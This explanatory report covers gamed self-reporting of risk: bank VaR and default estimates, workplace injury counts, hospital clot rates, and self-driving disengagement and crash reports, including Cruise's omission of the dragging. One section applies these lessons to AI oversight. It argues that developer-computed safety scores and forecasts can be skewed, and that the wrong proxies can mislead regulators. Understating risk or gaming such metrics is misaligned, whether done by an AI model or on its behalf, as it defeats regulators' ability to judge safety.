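Begley and colleagues collected the VaR and exceptions reported by 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The data covered 497 bank-quarters, each representing one bank for three months. An accurate 99% model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. This average was close to the expected rate because low counts before and after the financial crisis offset high counts during it. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the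 crisis of 2007–2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

The main test compared each bank with itself at other times, and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity, its shareholders' capital as a share of its assets, fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to underreporting risk by about 20%. The average bank in the sample needed $1.67 billion of capital for its trading risk in 2008, so a 20% reduction would be about $330 million.

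Exceptions are a good outcome to study because taking more risk should not produce more of them. If a struggling bank takes more risk, its VaR should rise, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in a hundred. An increase in exceptions means that the bank's VaR has not risen in line with its risk.

A bank's risk model could also have become less accurate without any gaming. A bank that was badly prepared for the crisis might have had a poor model and lost capital at the same time. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes permanent differences in skill, and comparing banks in the same quarter removes market shocks that hit everyone. Neither rules out the possibility that a bank's own model got worse just as its capital fell.

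#### The green-yellow line

To deal with this, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones, counting each bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters. A bank with three or fewer could expect to finish the year in the green zone, so it had a strong reason to report cautiously and avoid an investigation. A bank with four to eight could expect to finish in the yellow zone anyway, so further exceptions would hurt it less and it had a stronger incentive to underreport. The quality of banks' models should not change abruptly between three exceptions and four, since the difference is often luck.

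Among banks with two to seven previous exceptions, those above the line had 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, almost five times the 0.50 for those below it. The link between low equity and later exceptions was also stronger above the line. When the researchers moved the line to arbitrary points, they found no meaningful effect.

The comparison is limited because only 24 of the 445 observations were in the yellow group. The range from two to seven exceptions is also wide. An accurate model produces about two exceptions over three quarters, so a bank with seven probably has a worse model than a bank with two, whatever its incentives.

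The evidence also comes mostly from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues excluded mid-2007 through 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect of equity from zero after controlling for differences between banks and quarters. But banks had so few exceptions in calm years that even a real effect would have been hard to detect. Excluding only 2007, when models built on calm data were most likely to fail unexpectedly, changed the results little.

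Weakly capitalised banks also seem to have adjusted their reported VaR less in response to recent market volatility, although this result was statistically weaker (p = 0.08). They may have done this deliberately, or they may simply have postponed updates that would raise their capital requirements, but both count as gaming.

Banks sometimes report too much risk. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, by Tran, Gilder and Joseph, found that internal models at seven banks tended to overstate VaR. The very low exception counts before and after the crisis suggest the same. Banks in the green zone had good reason to leave a margin, but it disappeared when capital became scarce and regulators most needed accurate figures.

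### Two estimates for the same German firm

Lending allows a more direct comparison, because two banks often lend to the same firm. Older rules required the same capital for an unsecured loan to a safe company as for one to a shaky company. In 2007 the Basel II standard let banks use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it will fail to meet its debts within a year, and required less capital when that estimate was lower.

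In Germany, supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. Until they had finished, a bank had to submit risk estimates for all its loans, but the estimates determined its required capital for only some of them. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this to study 45 banks. It looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks when only one bank's estimate counted towards its capital. Both banks were estimating the same quantity, since a firm that defaults on one loan generally defaults on all of them.

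For the same firm in the same year, a bank's estimate of the probability of default was 22–29% lower when the estimate determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year. At the median reported probability of 0.38%, correcting an underestimate of this size would raise the capital required for an unsecured loan of €10 million from €519,000 to between €585,000 and €609,000.

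Defaults showed which estimates were wrong. These are the averages for 2008–2012:

| | Estimate sets capital | Estimate does not yet set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks predicted slightly too many defaults where the estimates had no effect on capital. When the estimates did affect capital, they predicted far too few in every year of the study. Germany went through both a downturn and a recovery during those years, so an unexpected recession can't explain the whole gap.

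Ordinary bad modelling can't explain the low estimates either, because the approved models were slightly better than the others at separating firms that would default from firms that wouldn't. They ranked borrowers sensibly but set their probabilities of default too low, so a validator who checked only the ranking would have passed them.

#### How the shortfall reached €34.7 billion

The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so cutting a very low probability saves more than making the same cut to a high one. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by reported probability and found the largest errors where the savings were greatest:

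| Reported probability of default | Actual rate divided by reported rate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using reported rates | Capital using actual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The group with the lowest reported default probabilities accounted for €24.4 billion of this. The total is rough and less cautious than the same-firm comparison, because it attributes the whole gap between predicted and actual defaults to the estimates, though some of it could be bad luck.

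#### Whether the banks knew

Banks seem to have known these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on loans for which they had reported less risk, even to the same firm in the same year. Supervisors did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment patterns and company accounts, but could do so for only 11,759 loan-years, a small part of the sample.

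An optimistic bank should charge less interest, but these banks charged more, which is evidence against a more innocent explanation for their low risk estimates. In that explanation, several banks assess a firm, and the one with the most optimistic model offers the best terms and wins the business. The register then contains too many optimistic estimates, even if no bank has deliberately understated a risk.

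Most of the error came from new lending. Banks' estimates for loans made in the year after the reform underpredicted defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than their estimates for loans made in the year before it, and by about 1 point more in 2010. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, so a supervisor watching for sudden downward revisions would have found nothing. Behn and colleagues think the banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not allege fraud.

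### Choosing a method that gives a lower figure

That discretion includes the choice of method. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examined this choice at 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. A bank can estimate VaR by applying past market movements to its current investments (historical simulation) or by generating many artificial scenarios (Monte Carlo simulation). It can also choose how much past data to use, with a minimum of one year.

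Banks that used Monte Carlo simulation reported about 10% more risk, and banks that used more than the minimum data reported about 50% more. Banks with low equity were 30% less likely to make these more conservative choices. Outside volatile periods, the less conservative methods did not lead to frequent exceptions, so the backtest gave banks little reason to avoid them.

A bank may have good reason to choose a looser method such as historical simulation, which is simpler. *Most EU banks use historical simulation approach to VAR* reports that 72% of the 54 European banks in a 2020 supervisory exercise used it. But simplicity doesn't explain why banks with less capital should prefer it. A later version of the study, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), also found that banks using the looser method had higher actual market risk but reported less of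 it.

One result is harder to interpret because weak banks seem to have picked the method that produced the higher risk figure. Banks that scaled up a one-day estimate reported 13% more risk than those that calculated a ten-day figure directly, and the researchers list direct calculation among the choices that weak banks avoid.

### Limits on internal models

Regulators have responded mainly by limiting how much a bank can gain from its own estimates. The Basel III package of 2017 set minimum values for some inputs and added an output floor. Regulators calculate a bank's required capital from its risk-weighted assets, and the floor prevents the bank's own models from reducing that total below 72.5% of the amount under the standard method.

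If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion, the floor raises the bank's figure to €72.5 billion. At a requirement of 8%, the bank then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.4 billion, and lowering its estimates further would not reduce that amount. But a bank whose models give €90 billion can still reduce its capital requirement by understating its risk, until its figure reaches the floor.

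Supervisors also inspected the models more closely. According to Behn and colleagues, the European Central Bank began a review in 2017 that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

In March 2026 US regulators proposed to go further by ending the use of internal models to set capital for lending at banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would also base capital for operational risk, such as fraud or system failures, on the volume of a bank's business. Banks could still use their own models for trading, with a standard method as a fallback.

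The trading models would have to calculate expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days, instead of VaR. Two banks can both have a VaR of $20 million even if one typically loses $25 million on its worst days and the other loses $200 million. The second bank would have a much higher expected shortfall.

Another proposal, from the Federal Reserve, would change how regulators calculate the capital surcharge for the largest banks. The surcharge depends partly on year-end figures, so a bank can reduce it by shrinking certain activities for a few days. The proposal would use annual averages of daily or monthly values for some of these figures, so a bank would have to keep the activity low all year to get the same benefit.

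The rules are not final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026 that the Fed expected to finish them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

Basel III halves the capital penalties for failing the trading backtest. Sizova (2021) argues in *Banks' Next Top Model* that this will encourage underreporting. Sizova also found that after the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported less risk and had more exceptions.

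### Reasons to keep internal models

When a standard method requires the same capital for every corporate loan, a bank can earn more by lending to riskier firms at higher rates. Internal models were supposed to remove this incentive, and partly did. German banks that adopted them increased lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and favoured borrowers with low estimated risk. Those were also the borrowers whose risk the banks understated most. Behn and colleagues do not try to calculate whether the reform did more harm than good.

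Banks also know things about their investments that a general formula leaves out. If a regulator ignores that knowledge, banks have less reason to collect it for regulatory purposes. In Leitner and Yilmaz's model, closer monitoring can have a similar effect. A single official model would also miss the same risks at every bank. Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks' modelling choices were already becoming more alike, which makes the system more vulnerable to a shared mistake.

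Regulators could keep the models and improve the test. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter. If a market crash gives every bank six exceptions, the models probably share a weakness. If one bank has twelve while the others have two, regulators have more reason to suspect that bank of underreporting. Begley and colleagues also suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank underreported.

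Behn and colleagues doubt that official models would solve the problem, because banks would change their lending to suit those models too. The output floor looks more dependable, based on the evidence from Germany. It works even if supervisors can't tell which estimates are wrong, although it loses some of the information in the estimates that are right.

### Applying the banking evidence to AI

The German study could test the banks' estimates because firms default often. Its 2008 data covered 51,332 loans for which the banks' own estimates determined their capital requirements. Those estimates implied about 785 defaults over the following year, but about 1,565 occurred. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference that large, even if some defaults were related.

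Suppose an AI developer makes an error of the same size, estimating the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per system when it is really 1 in 500. With a hundred independent systems in use for a year, the chance of no catastrophe is 90% at the estimated risk and 82% at the true risk, so a year without one would be almost no help in detecting the error.

AI developers have the same incentive as the banks to underestimate risk if a low estimate brings them permission or money. The size of the banks' errors doesn't carry over to AI, however, because it depended on the price of capital and the shape of a particular formula. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal, would adapt several Basel III mechanisms to AI systems that developers use internally. Measures including hours of adversarial testing and an "Alignment Robustness Score" would determine how strong the safeguards must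 be, much as risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank must hold. If developers calculated the score themselves, they would have the same reason as the German banks to skew it in their favor, and regulators would have no steady supply of outcomes like loan defaults to check it against.

Regulators could still borrow the same-firm comparison. They could ask an independent evaluator who gains nothing from a low estimate to assess a model's risk from the same evidence as its developer. If developers' estimates were consistently lower across many models, regulators would have evidence of bias without waiting for a catastrophe. But there are far fewer frontier AI models than German firms with two lenders, and the evaluator could also be wrong.

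Developers could also forecast more common events, such as how many times a safeguard will fail in the next three months. Regulators could backtest those forecasts within a year, as long as someone other than the developer counted the failures.

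## Accident, injury and near-miss counts compared with independent records

Unlike a bank's trading losses, which appear in its accounts whether or not its risk model predicted them, workplace injuries are not recorded automatically. In the United States, employers keep logs of their own workers' injuries, and the government uses these logs to compile national statistics and choose which workplaces to inspect. An employer with a low count looks safer and attracts less attention. Researchers who have compared the official counts with insurance claims and hospital files have usually found large gaps.

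### Estimating the injuries that nobody recorded

Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's statistical agency for labour, surveys a sample of employers about the injuries in their logs. State workers' compensation systems, which pay injured workers, have separate records. By linking the two sets of records person by person, researchers can count the injuries that appear in only one. They can also estimate how many appear in neither, using a method from wildlife biology called capture-recapture:

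**estimated total = (cases in list A × cases in list B) / cases in both lists**

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, used it in six states. They looked at injuries from 1998–2001 that kept people off work long enough to qualify for compensation, which meant more than three days in most of the states. In Washington State the survey represented 110,312 such injuries, the compensation system had 200,254, and 104,664 were in both. The survey had therefore picked up 52% of the compensation cases. If it also picked up 52% of the other injuries, the total was

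(110,312 × 200,254) / 104,664 ≈ 211,000

and about 5,000 injuries were in neither list.

These are the estimates for all six states, adjusted for differences in workers, injuries and employers:

| State | Share in compensation records | Share in the survey | Share in the survey if the lists are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 52% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 71% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 45% |
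| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 53% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 37% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 53% |

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, which is probably false. Often the same person at a company fills in both forms, and a worker who never tells a supervisor about an injury will rarely appear in either list. Injuries missing from one list are then more likely to be missing from the other, and the formula underestimates the total. For the last column, Boden and Ozonoff dropped this assumption and instead assumed that the odds of an injury reaching the compensation system were five times as high if the employer had also reported it to the survey.

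Errors in linking the records have the opposite effect. If the researchers failed to match a tenth of the Oregon injuries that were in both lists, correcting this would reduce the estimated total from about 136,000 to 122,000 and raise the survey's unadjusted share from 56% to 62%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* gives several reasons why such errors are likely. The survey samples single locations, while compensation records cover whole firms. The rules also differ, so an injury from horseplay belongs in the employer's log but may not qualify for compensation. In some instances, the linked studies could use no more than about a quarter of the survey's cases. The Bureau reports estimated undercounts ranging from 20% to 70%, and notes that other research found a small undercount.

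The method has performed well where researchers could check it. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* compared estimates from two Norwegian registers of deaths at work with the number of deaths recorded across four registers, and found no difference beyond chance. However, deaths are easier to identify than back injuries, so errors in linking records should be rarer for deaths.

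The largest estimate comes from a Michigan study, *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006), which linked records for 1999–2001 and looked at cases with more than seven days off work. The survey implied 30,800 such cases a year. Combining it with compensation records gave 79,379, and capture-recapture gave 95,033, so the survey had missed 61% to 68% of them. Rosenman and colleagues then applied this undercount to injuries of every length and concluded that Michigan had about 869,000 a year, three times the official figure. This step is weaker than the rest because they had no linked data on shorter absences. The survey contained about three quarters of the total when they matched companies instead of people and assumed wherever possible that two records described the same case.

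National figures for deaths at work had a similar problem until 1992, when the Bureau stopped relying on employers and began combining death certificates, police reports, newspaper articles and other records. Rosenman (2016) reports in *OSHA, Well Past Its Infancy, but Still Learning How to Count Injuries and Illnesses* that the number of known deaths from workplace accidents doubled. For amputations, burns, crushing injuries and skull fractures in Michigan, the employer survey still counted only 37% to 48% of the cases that the state found in medical and compensation records.

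### A compulsory report checked against hospital files

A survey response has few consequences for an employer, because the Bureau keeps it confidential. But a report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, can lead to an inspection. Since 2015, Michigan employers have had to tell the state's branch of OSHA within 24 hours when a worker is hospitalised overnight with an acute work injury, except after a road accident. The state's 134 hospitals separately report such patients to a public-health programme.

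Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, matched the two sets of reports for 2016–2018:

| Who reported the worker | Workers |
|---|---|
| Employer and hospital | 611 |
| Employer only | 649 |
| Hospital only | 1,627 |
| Total | 2,887 |

Employers had reported 1,260 of the 2,887 workers, or 43.6%. The yearly rate rose from 42% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Companies with 250 or more employees complied more often, and those with ten or fewer less often.

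Even 43.6% is probably too high, because the total leaves out workers whom nobody reported. The hospitals' list was clearly incomplete, since it contained fewer than half of the workers employers had reported. Applying the capture-recapture formula to these figures gives a total of about 4,600 and a reporting rate of 27%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the lists are independent and that the researchers recognised every worker on both.

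Some employers misunderstood the rule and sent in 257 reports that it did not require, covering heart attacks, road accidents and visits to emergency departments. A company trying to hide injuries would be unlikely to report more than it had to, so at least some of the underreporting is probably due to confusion. Underreporting through confusion can affect safety in the same way as deliberate concealment. Inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces, and in 246 of them the employer had still not corrected the hazard that put the worker in hospital.

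### Where the missing reports are lost

Employers' failure to notice serious injuries does not seem to be the main difficulty in counting them. Rosenman describes two federal surveys of workers who had gone to emergency departments, in which employers were unaware of only 3–4% of the injuries. But only 20–25% of the workers agreed to an interview, and those who had hidden an injury from their employer may have been less willing to talk.

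Workers often don't tell their employers about less serious injuries. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed twenty American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or to workers' compensation. The range is so wide partly because the studies counted different things, from any injury among apprentice carpenters to low back pain among nursing-home staff. Workers reported severe injuries more often. In two Michigan studies, about 70% of people with work-related pain or strain had not filed for compensation, compared with about a quarter of those who had missed more than a week of work. If this pattern extends to events that hurt nobody, near-miss counts will be the least complete.

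Workers gave several reasons for not reporting, including fear, paperwork and a belief that injuries were part of the job. Some employers fear that reporting will raise their insurance costs or lose them contracts, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Employers or workers had pressured more than a third of the health practitioners GAO surveyed to provide insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to go in the log. An injury that needs only first aid generally doesn't count, so using a bandage instead of stitches can keep a case out of the log without anyone falsifying a record.

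OSHA was poorly placed to notice inaccurate injury counts. Each year it audited about 250 of roughly 130,000 workplaces, around two years after the injuries. It did not always require inspectors to interview workers, who were the only source of information other than the employer.

Boden and Ozonoff's table fits the idea that incentives affect how completely injuries are recorded. Injured workers lose money if they are missing from the compensation records but not if they are missing from the employer's log, so they have no reason to check the log. Compensation records were more complete than the survey in every one of the six states except Minnesota. However, the states differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of incentives.

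#### Supervisors and safety climate

In 2008 the psychologist Tahira Probst and two colleagues compared the injury logs of nearly forty contractors at one large construction site with medical claims under a shared insurance scheme. Contractors with a poor safety climate, meaning that their employees shared a sense that the organisation cared little about safety, left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in their logs. Those with a good safety climate left out 47%.

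A difference that large can lead a client who compares recorded injuries to hire the more dangerous contractor. A contractor with a poor safety climate and 50 injuries would record about 10 of them, while one with a good climate and 30 injuries would record about 16.

Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, later surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations. Enforcement of safety rules by an employee's own supervisor predicted unreported accidents more consistently than the organisation-wide safety climate did. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* compared what 214 hospital employees said about their injuries with the hospital's register. The two agreed only 36% of the time, and emotional exhaustion was the strongest predictor of underreporting. Both studies rely on workers' own accounts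 of accidents they had not reported, so they are weaker evidence than matched records.

Job security may also affect reporting. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimated that 22.6% of injuries to workers in insecure jobs were missing from both the official register and an insurer's records, compared with 15% for workers in standard jobs. An employer's injury count could therefore fall after it replaced permanent staff with temporary workers, even if the work was no safer.

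#### Bonuses for low injury rates

Some employers reward workers for low injury counts, for example with $100 each if nobody reports an injury all year. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had such a scheme in 2010. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% had one if potential clients asked to see their injury rates, compared with 13% if clients did not ask. Companies seem to have passed the pressure for low rates on to their workers, although companies with more dangerous work might be more likely both to be asked for their rates and to offer bonuses.

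Experts told GAO that these bonuses discourage reporting, particularly when a whole team loses its reward because one member reports an injury. But only two of six studies on safety incentives looked at reporting, and neither found an effect. One asked nurses how often people in their workplace reported injuries, which is a poor way to detect concealed injuries. Researchers seldom have the medical records needed for a better test.

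There is stronger evidence that punishment discourages reporting. EHS Today's *Union Carpenters* describes a survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters in which reporting was 50% less prevalent where workers faced discipline for getting hurt. Kyung and colleagues, summarizing the same survey, list incentives for avoiding injury among the factors associated with more reporting, the opposite of what GAO's experts expected. The apprentices described their own workplaces only once, so neither association proves a cause. GAO also found one study of drug testing after accidents, at a large retail chain, which provided evidence that the tests discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries.

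### Texas City and the wrong proxy

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions, so the refinery's records may well have been incomplete.

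Even accurate injury records would not have revealed the main danger, an explosion. Most injuries at a refinery are falls, cuts and strains, which an employer can reduce with handrails, gloves and training. An explosion happens when flammable material escapes and ignites, which depends on things like worn pipes, faulty gauges and how operators start up a unit. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions.

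The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reached a similar conclusion in 2007. In 2004 the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, yet three workers died there that year. Hazardous material escaped from the refinery's equipment 607 times in 2004, up from 399 in 2002.

There were more specific warnings too. The explosion happened because operators starting up a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. Liquid had also risen too high during most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, but BP had not investigated these as near misses.

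The rise in leaks might have been partly due to better recording, and nobody could have calculated the probability of an explosion from it. Leaks were still a better proxy for explosion risk than the injury rate, because a leak, unlike a sprained ankle, is an early step towards an explosion. An AI developer could make BP's mistake by accurately counting a chatbot's offensive answers and treating a decline as evidence about catastrophic risk. Auditing the count would not fix this, because the developer would be counting the wrong thing.

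### Hospitals that find more because they look harder

Hospitals also depend on staff to report their own mistakes. In a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Paul Barach and Stephen Small wrote that between 50% and 96% of adverse events (harm caused by medical care) go unreported. The range reflects earlier studies with different methods and definitions. It shows that underreporting is severe, but it is too wide to correct any one hospital's count, because 100 reports could mean anywhere from 200 to 2,500 events.

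Regulators can count diagnoses in billing records instead of relying on voluntary reports, but hospitals that test more patients then record more cases, a problem called surveillance bias. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues showed this in *JAMA* in 2013, using a publicly reported rate of blood clots in the deep veins or lungs after surgery. Many of these clots cause no symptoms, and hospitals find those only by scanning for them.

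The researchers used Medicare claims for about 955,000 patients who had one of eleven major operations at nearly 2,800 hospitals. They sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients. The risk-adjusted rate of clots rose with each group, from 5.0 per 1,000 patients in the group that scanned least to 13.5 in the group that scanned most. Hospitals with better staffing, accreditation and facilities gave more patients the recommended treatment to prevent clots, yet had a higher clot rate, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8.

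Some of the pattern could arise because hospitals with more clots have more reason to scan. Risk adjustment based on billing records also misses differences in how sick patients are. But neither explanation easily accounts for better-equipped hospitals doing more to prevent clots and still appearing to have more of them. A patient who used the published rate to choose a hospital could easily have picked one that looked less carefully for clots. A hospital could improve its score by scanning fewer patients, which would leave some dangerous clots untreated.

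### What a rise in near-miss reports can mean

Barach and Small recommended that medicine collect near misses, which they said occur 3 to 300 times as often as adverse events. Larger numbers make trends easier to see, but a trend in reports has at least three possible explanations. Suppose an organisation's near-miss reports rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in a year:

| What happened | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
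|---|---|---|---|
| The year before | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Safety got worse | 15,000 | 10% | 1,500 |
| Only reporting improved | 10,000 | 15% | 1,500 |
| Safety and reporting both improved | 7,500 | 20% | 1,500 |

The last case is quite plausible. Managers who start taking safety seriously may both fix hazards and persuade staff to speak up. GAO's review found that employers who required workers to report near misses were more likely to have better injury reporting. A scheme that protects people who report, as aviation's does, should also produce more reports without making flying more dangerous. A regulator who treated every rise in reports as a sign of worsening safety would penalise these improvements.

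To tell the cases apart, a checker needs to estimate what share of near misses staff report. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of shifts, using video or equipment logs, and check whether staff reported each near miss they find. If they find 400 near misses and staff had reported 80, the share is 20%. The estimated total is then 1,500 / 0.2 = 7,500, so safety has improved. If staff had reported only 40 of the 400, the estimate would be 15,000. This is the capture-recapture formula again, with the random sample as the second list.

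The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 40 near misses instead of 400, reviewers would expect to find reports for either 8 or 4 of them, a difference that chance could easily produce. They must also search equally hard and use the same definition each year, or surveillance bias will affect the second measure too.

Counts of serious harm from death certificates or insurance claims can be used to check reported figures. If near-miss reports rise while independently recorded injuries fall, the rise more likely reflects better reporting than greater danger. No comparable record of outcomes exists for AI catastrophes, so random sampling matters more. A developer that keeps its models' transcripts could let an outside reviewer draw a random sample of them.

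### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars have the longest record of mandatory safety reporting of any AI system. Under rules from 2014, companies testing them in California with a safety driver had to report their number of disengagements each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement was a switch out of self-driving mode, either because the technology had detected a failure or because the driver had to take over immediately for safety.

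Each company had to judge for itself which takeovers met the second half of that definition. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, replayed drivers' takeovers in a simulator and counted those it judged necessary for safety. Its first report, covering 424,000 miles, counted 69, including 13 in which the simulation predicted that the car would have hit something. This was a reasonable reading of the rule, and the simulations gave more information than a raw count. But a company that counted every cautious takeover would have looked far worse with the same car.

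Companies also tested in different places. A car on an empty suburban road gives its driver few reasons to intervene, while one in central San Francisco meets cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans. Newspapers nevertheless turned the figures into league tables, and in 2019 the Chinese company Baidu came out on top:

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Baidu | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 13,219 |
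| Cruise | 12,221 |

In 2018 Baidu averaged about 206 miles per disengagement. Its 2019 figure was based on just six disengagements in 108,300 miles, so the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 8,300 miles to one in 49,000. Waymo drove 1.45 million miles in 2019. The ranking would have been unreliable even if the companies had counted disengagements in the same way and tested on the same streets.

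More dangerously, a safety driver who knows that takeovers count against the company may wait a little longer before taking over. There is no proof that any company encouraged this, but the measure rewarded it. In early 2020, Waymo and Cruise both argued publicly that disengagement counts were a poor indicator of whether a car was safe.

The reports also left out many cars. They covered only testing, so they excluded miles driven under a permit for commercial service. Tesla reported almost no self-driving miles in California for years because it classified its software as driver assistance, which the rule did not cover.

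In April 2025 the DMV proposed ending the disengagement report. Companies would instead report hard braking, cars stuck on the road, and system failures that affect driving. Hard braking is easier to define in numbers than a disengagement, and a car's sensors record it, which leaves less to the company's judgement. But a company could still reduce the count by making its cars brake less sharply, even when they should brake hard.

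### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began collecting crash reports in June 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance that can steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window includes crashes in which the software switched itself off just before the collision, which would otherwise not be counted.

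NHTSA's first figures on driver-assistance crashes, published in 2022, listed 392 crashes, 273 of them involving Teslas. Tesla had many more cars with driver assistance in use than most of its competitors, and the figures did not include miles driven. Tesla also had more crashes to report because, like the hospitals that scanned more patients, it had better detection. Its cars send data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained.

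An amendment in June 2025 narrowed the reporting rule and gave companies five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. A driver-assistance crash now counts only if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the crash involves someone outside a vehicle, such as a pedestrian. A car needing a tow is no longer enough. Minor crashes of self-driving cars count only if the property damage exceeds $1,000. The changes reduced paperwork on minor crashes, but a drop in reports after June 2025 is not evidence of safer cars unless the analyst applies the new definition to the earlier crashes too.

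The order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep a crash narrative from the public as confidential business information. When Tesla began reporting robotaxi crashes in 2025, it withheld the narratives, while Waymo published its own. NHTSA could read both, but outside researchers could not tell whether a Tesla had caused a crash or had been hit by another car while stopped at a red light.

Crash narratives matter more now that people sometimes drive these cars remotely. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had filed four more crash reports, one of them classified as a remote operator collision. Whether such a crash counts against the software depends on why the operator had taken control, and a crash count doesn't include that information.

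#### Cruise's missing sentence

The clearest proven case of misreporting involves Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed a report with NHTSA the next day and another within ten days. Both described the collision but left out the dragging. More than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. At those meetings, Cruise staff tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed bad leadership and hostility towards regulators, and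 did not find that employees had set out to deceive.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 |

Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission goes further than the law firm's finding, and is why this is proved misreporting rather than a dispute about wording.

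The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped operating nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the sanction for silence was large because it included losing the permission to operate. But the DMV had also judged the cars unsafe, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to the incomplete account.

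A count of crashes would not have exposed Cruise's omission, because Cruise did report the crash and the total was correct. The company left information out of its description of the crash, and this emerged because video existed and more than one agency was asking questions.

#### Late reports from Tesla

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting in August 2025. The agency said Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, although NHTSA's order required them within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

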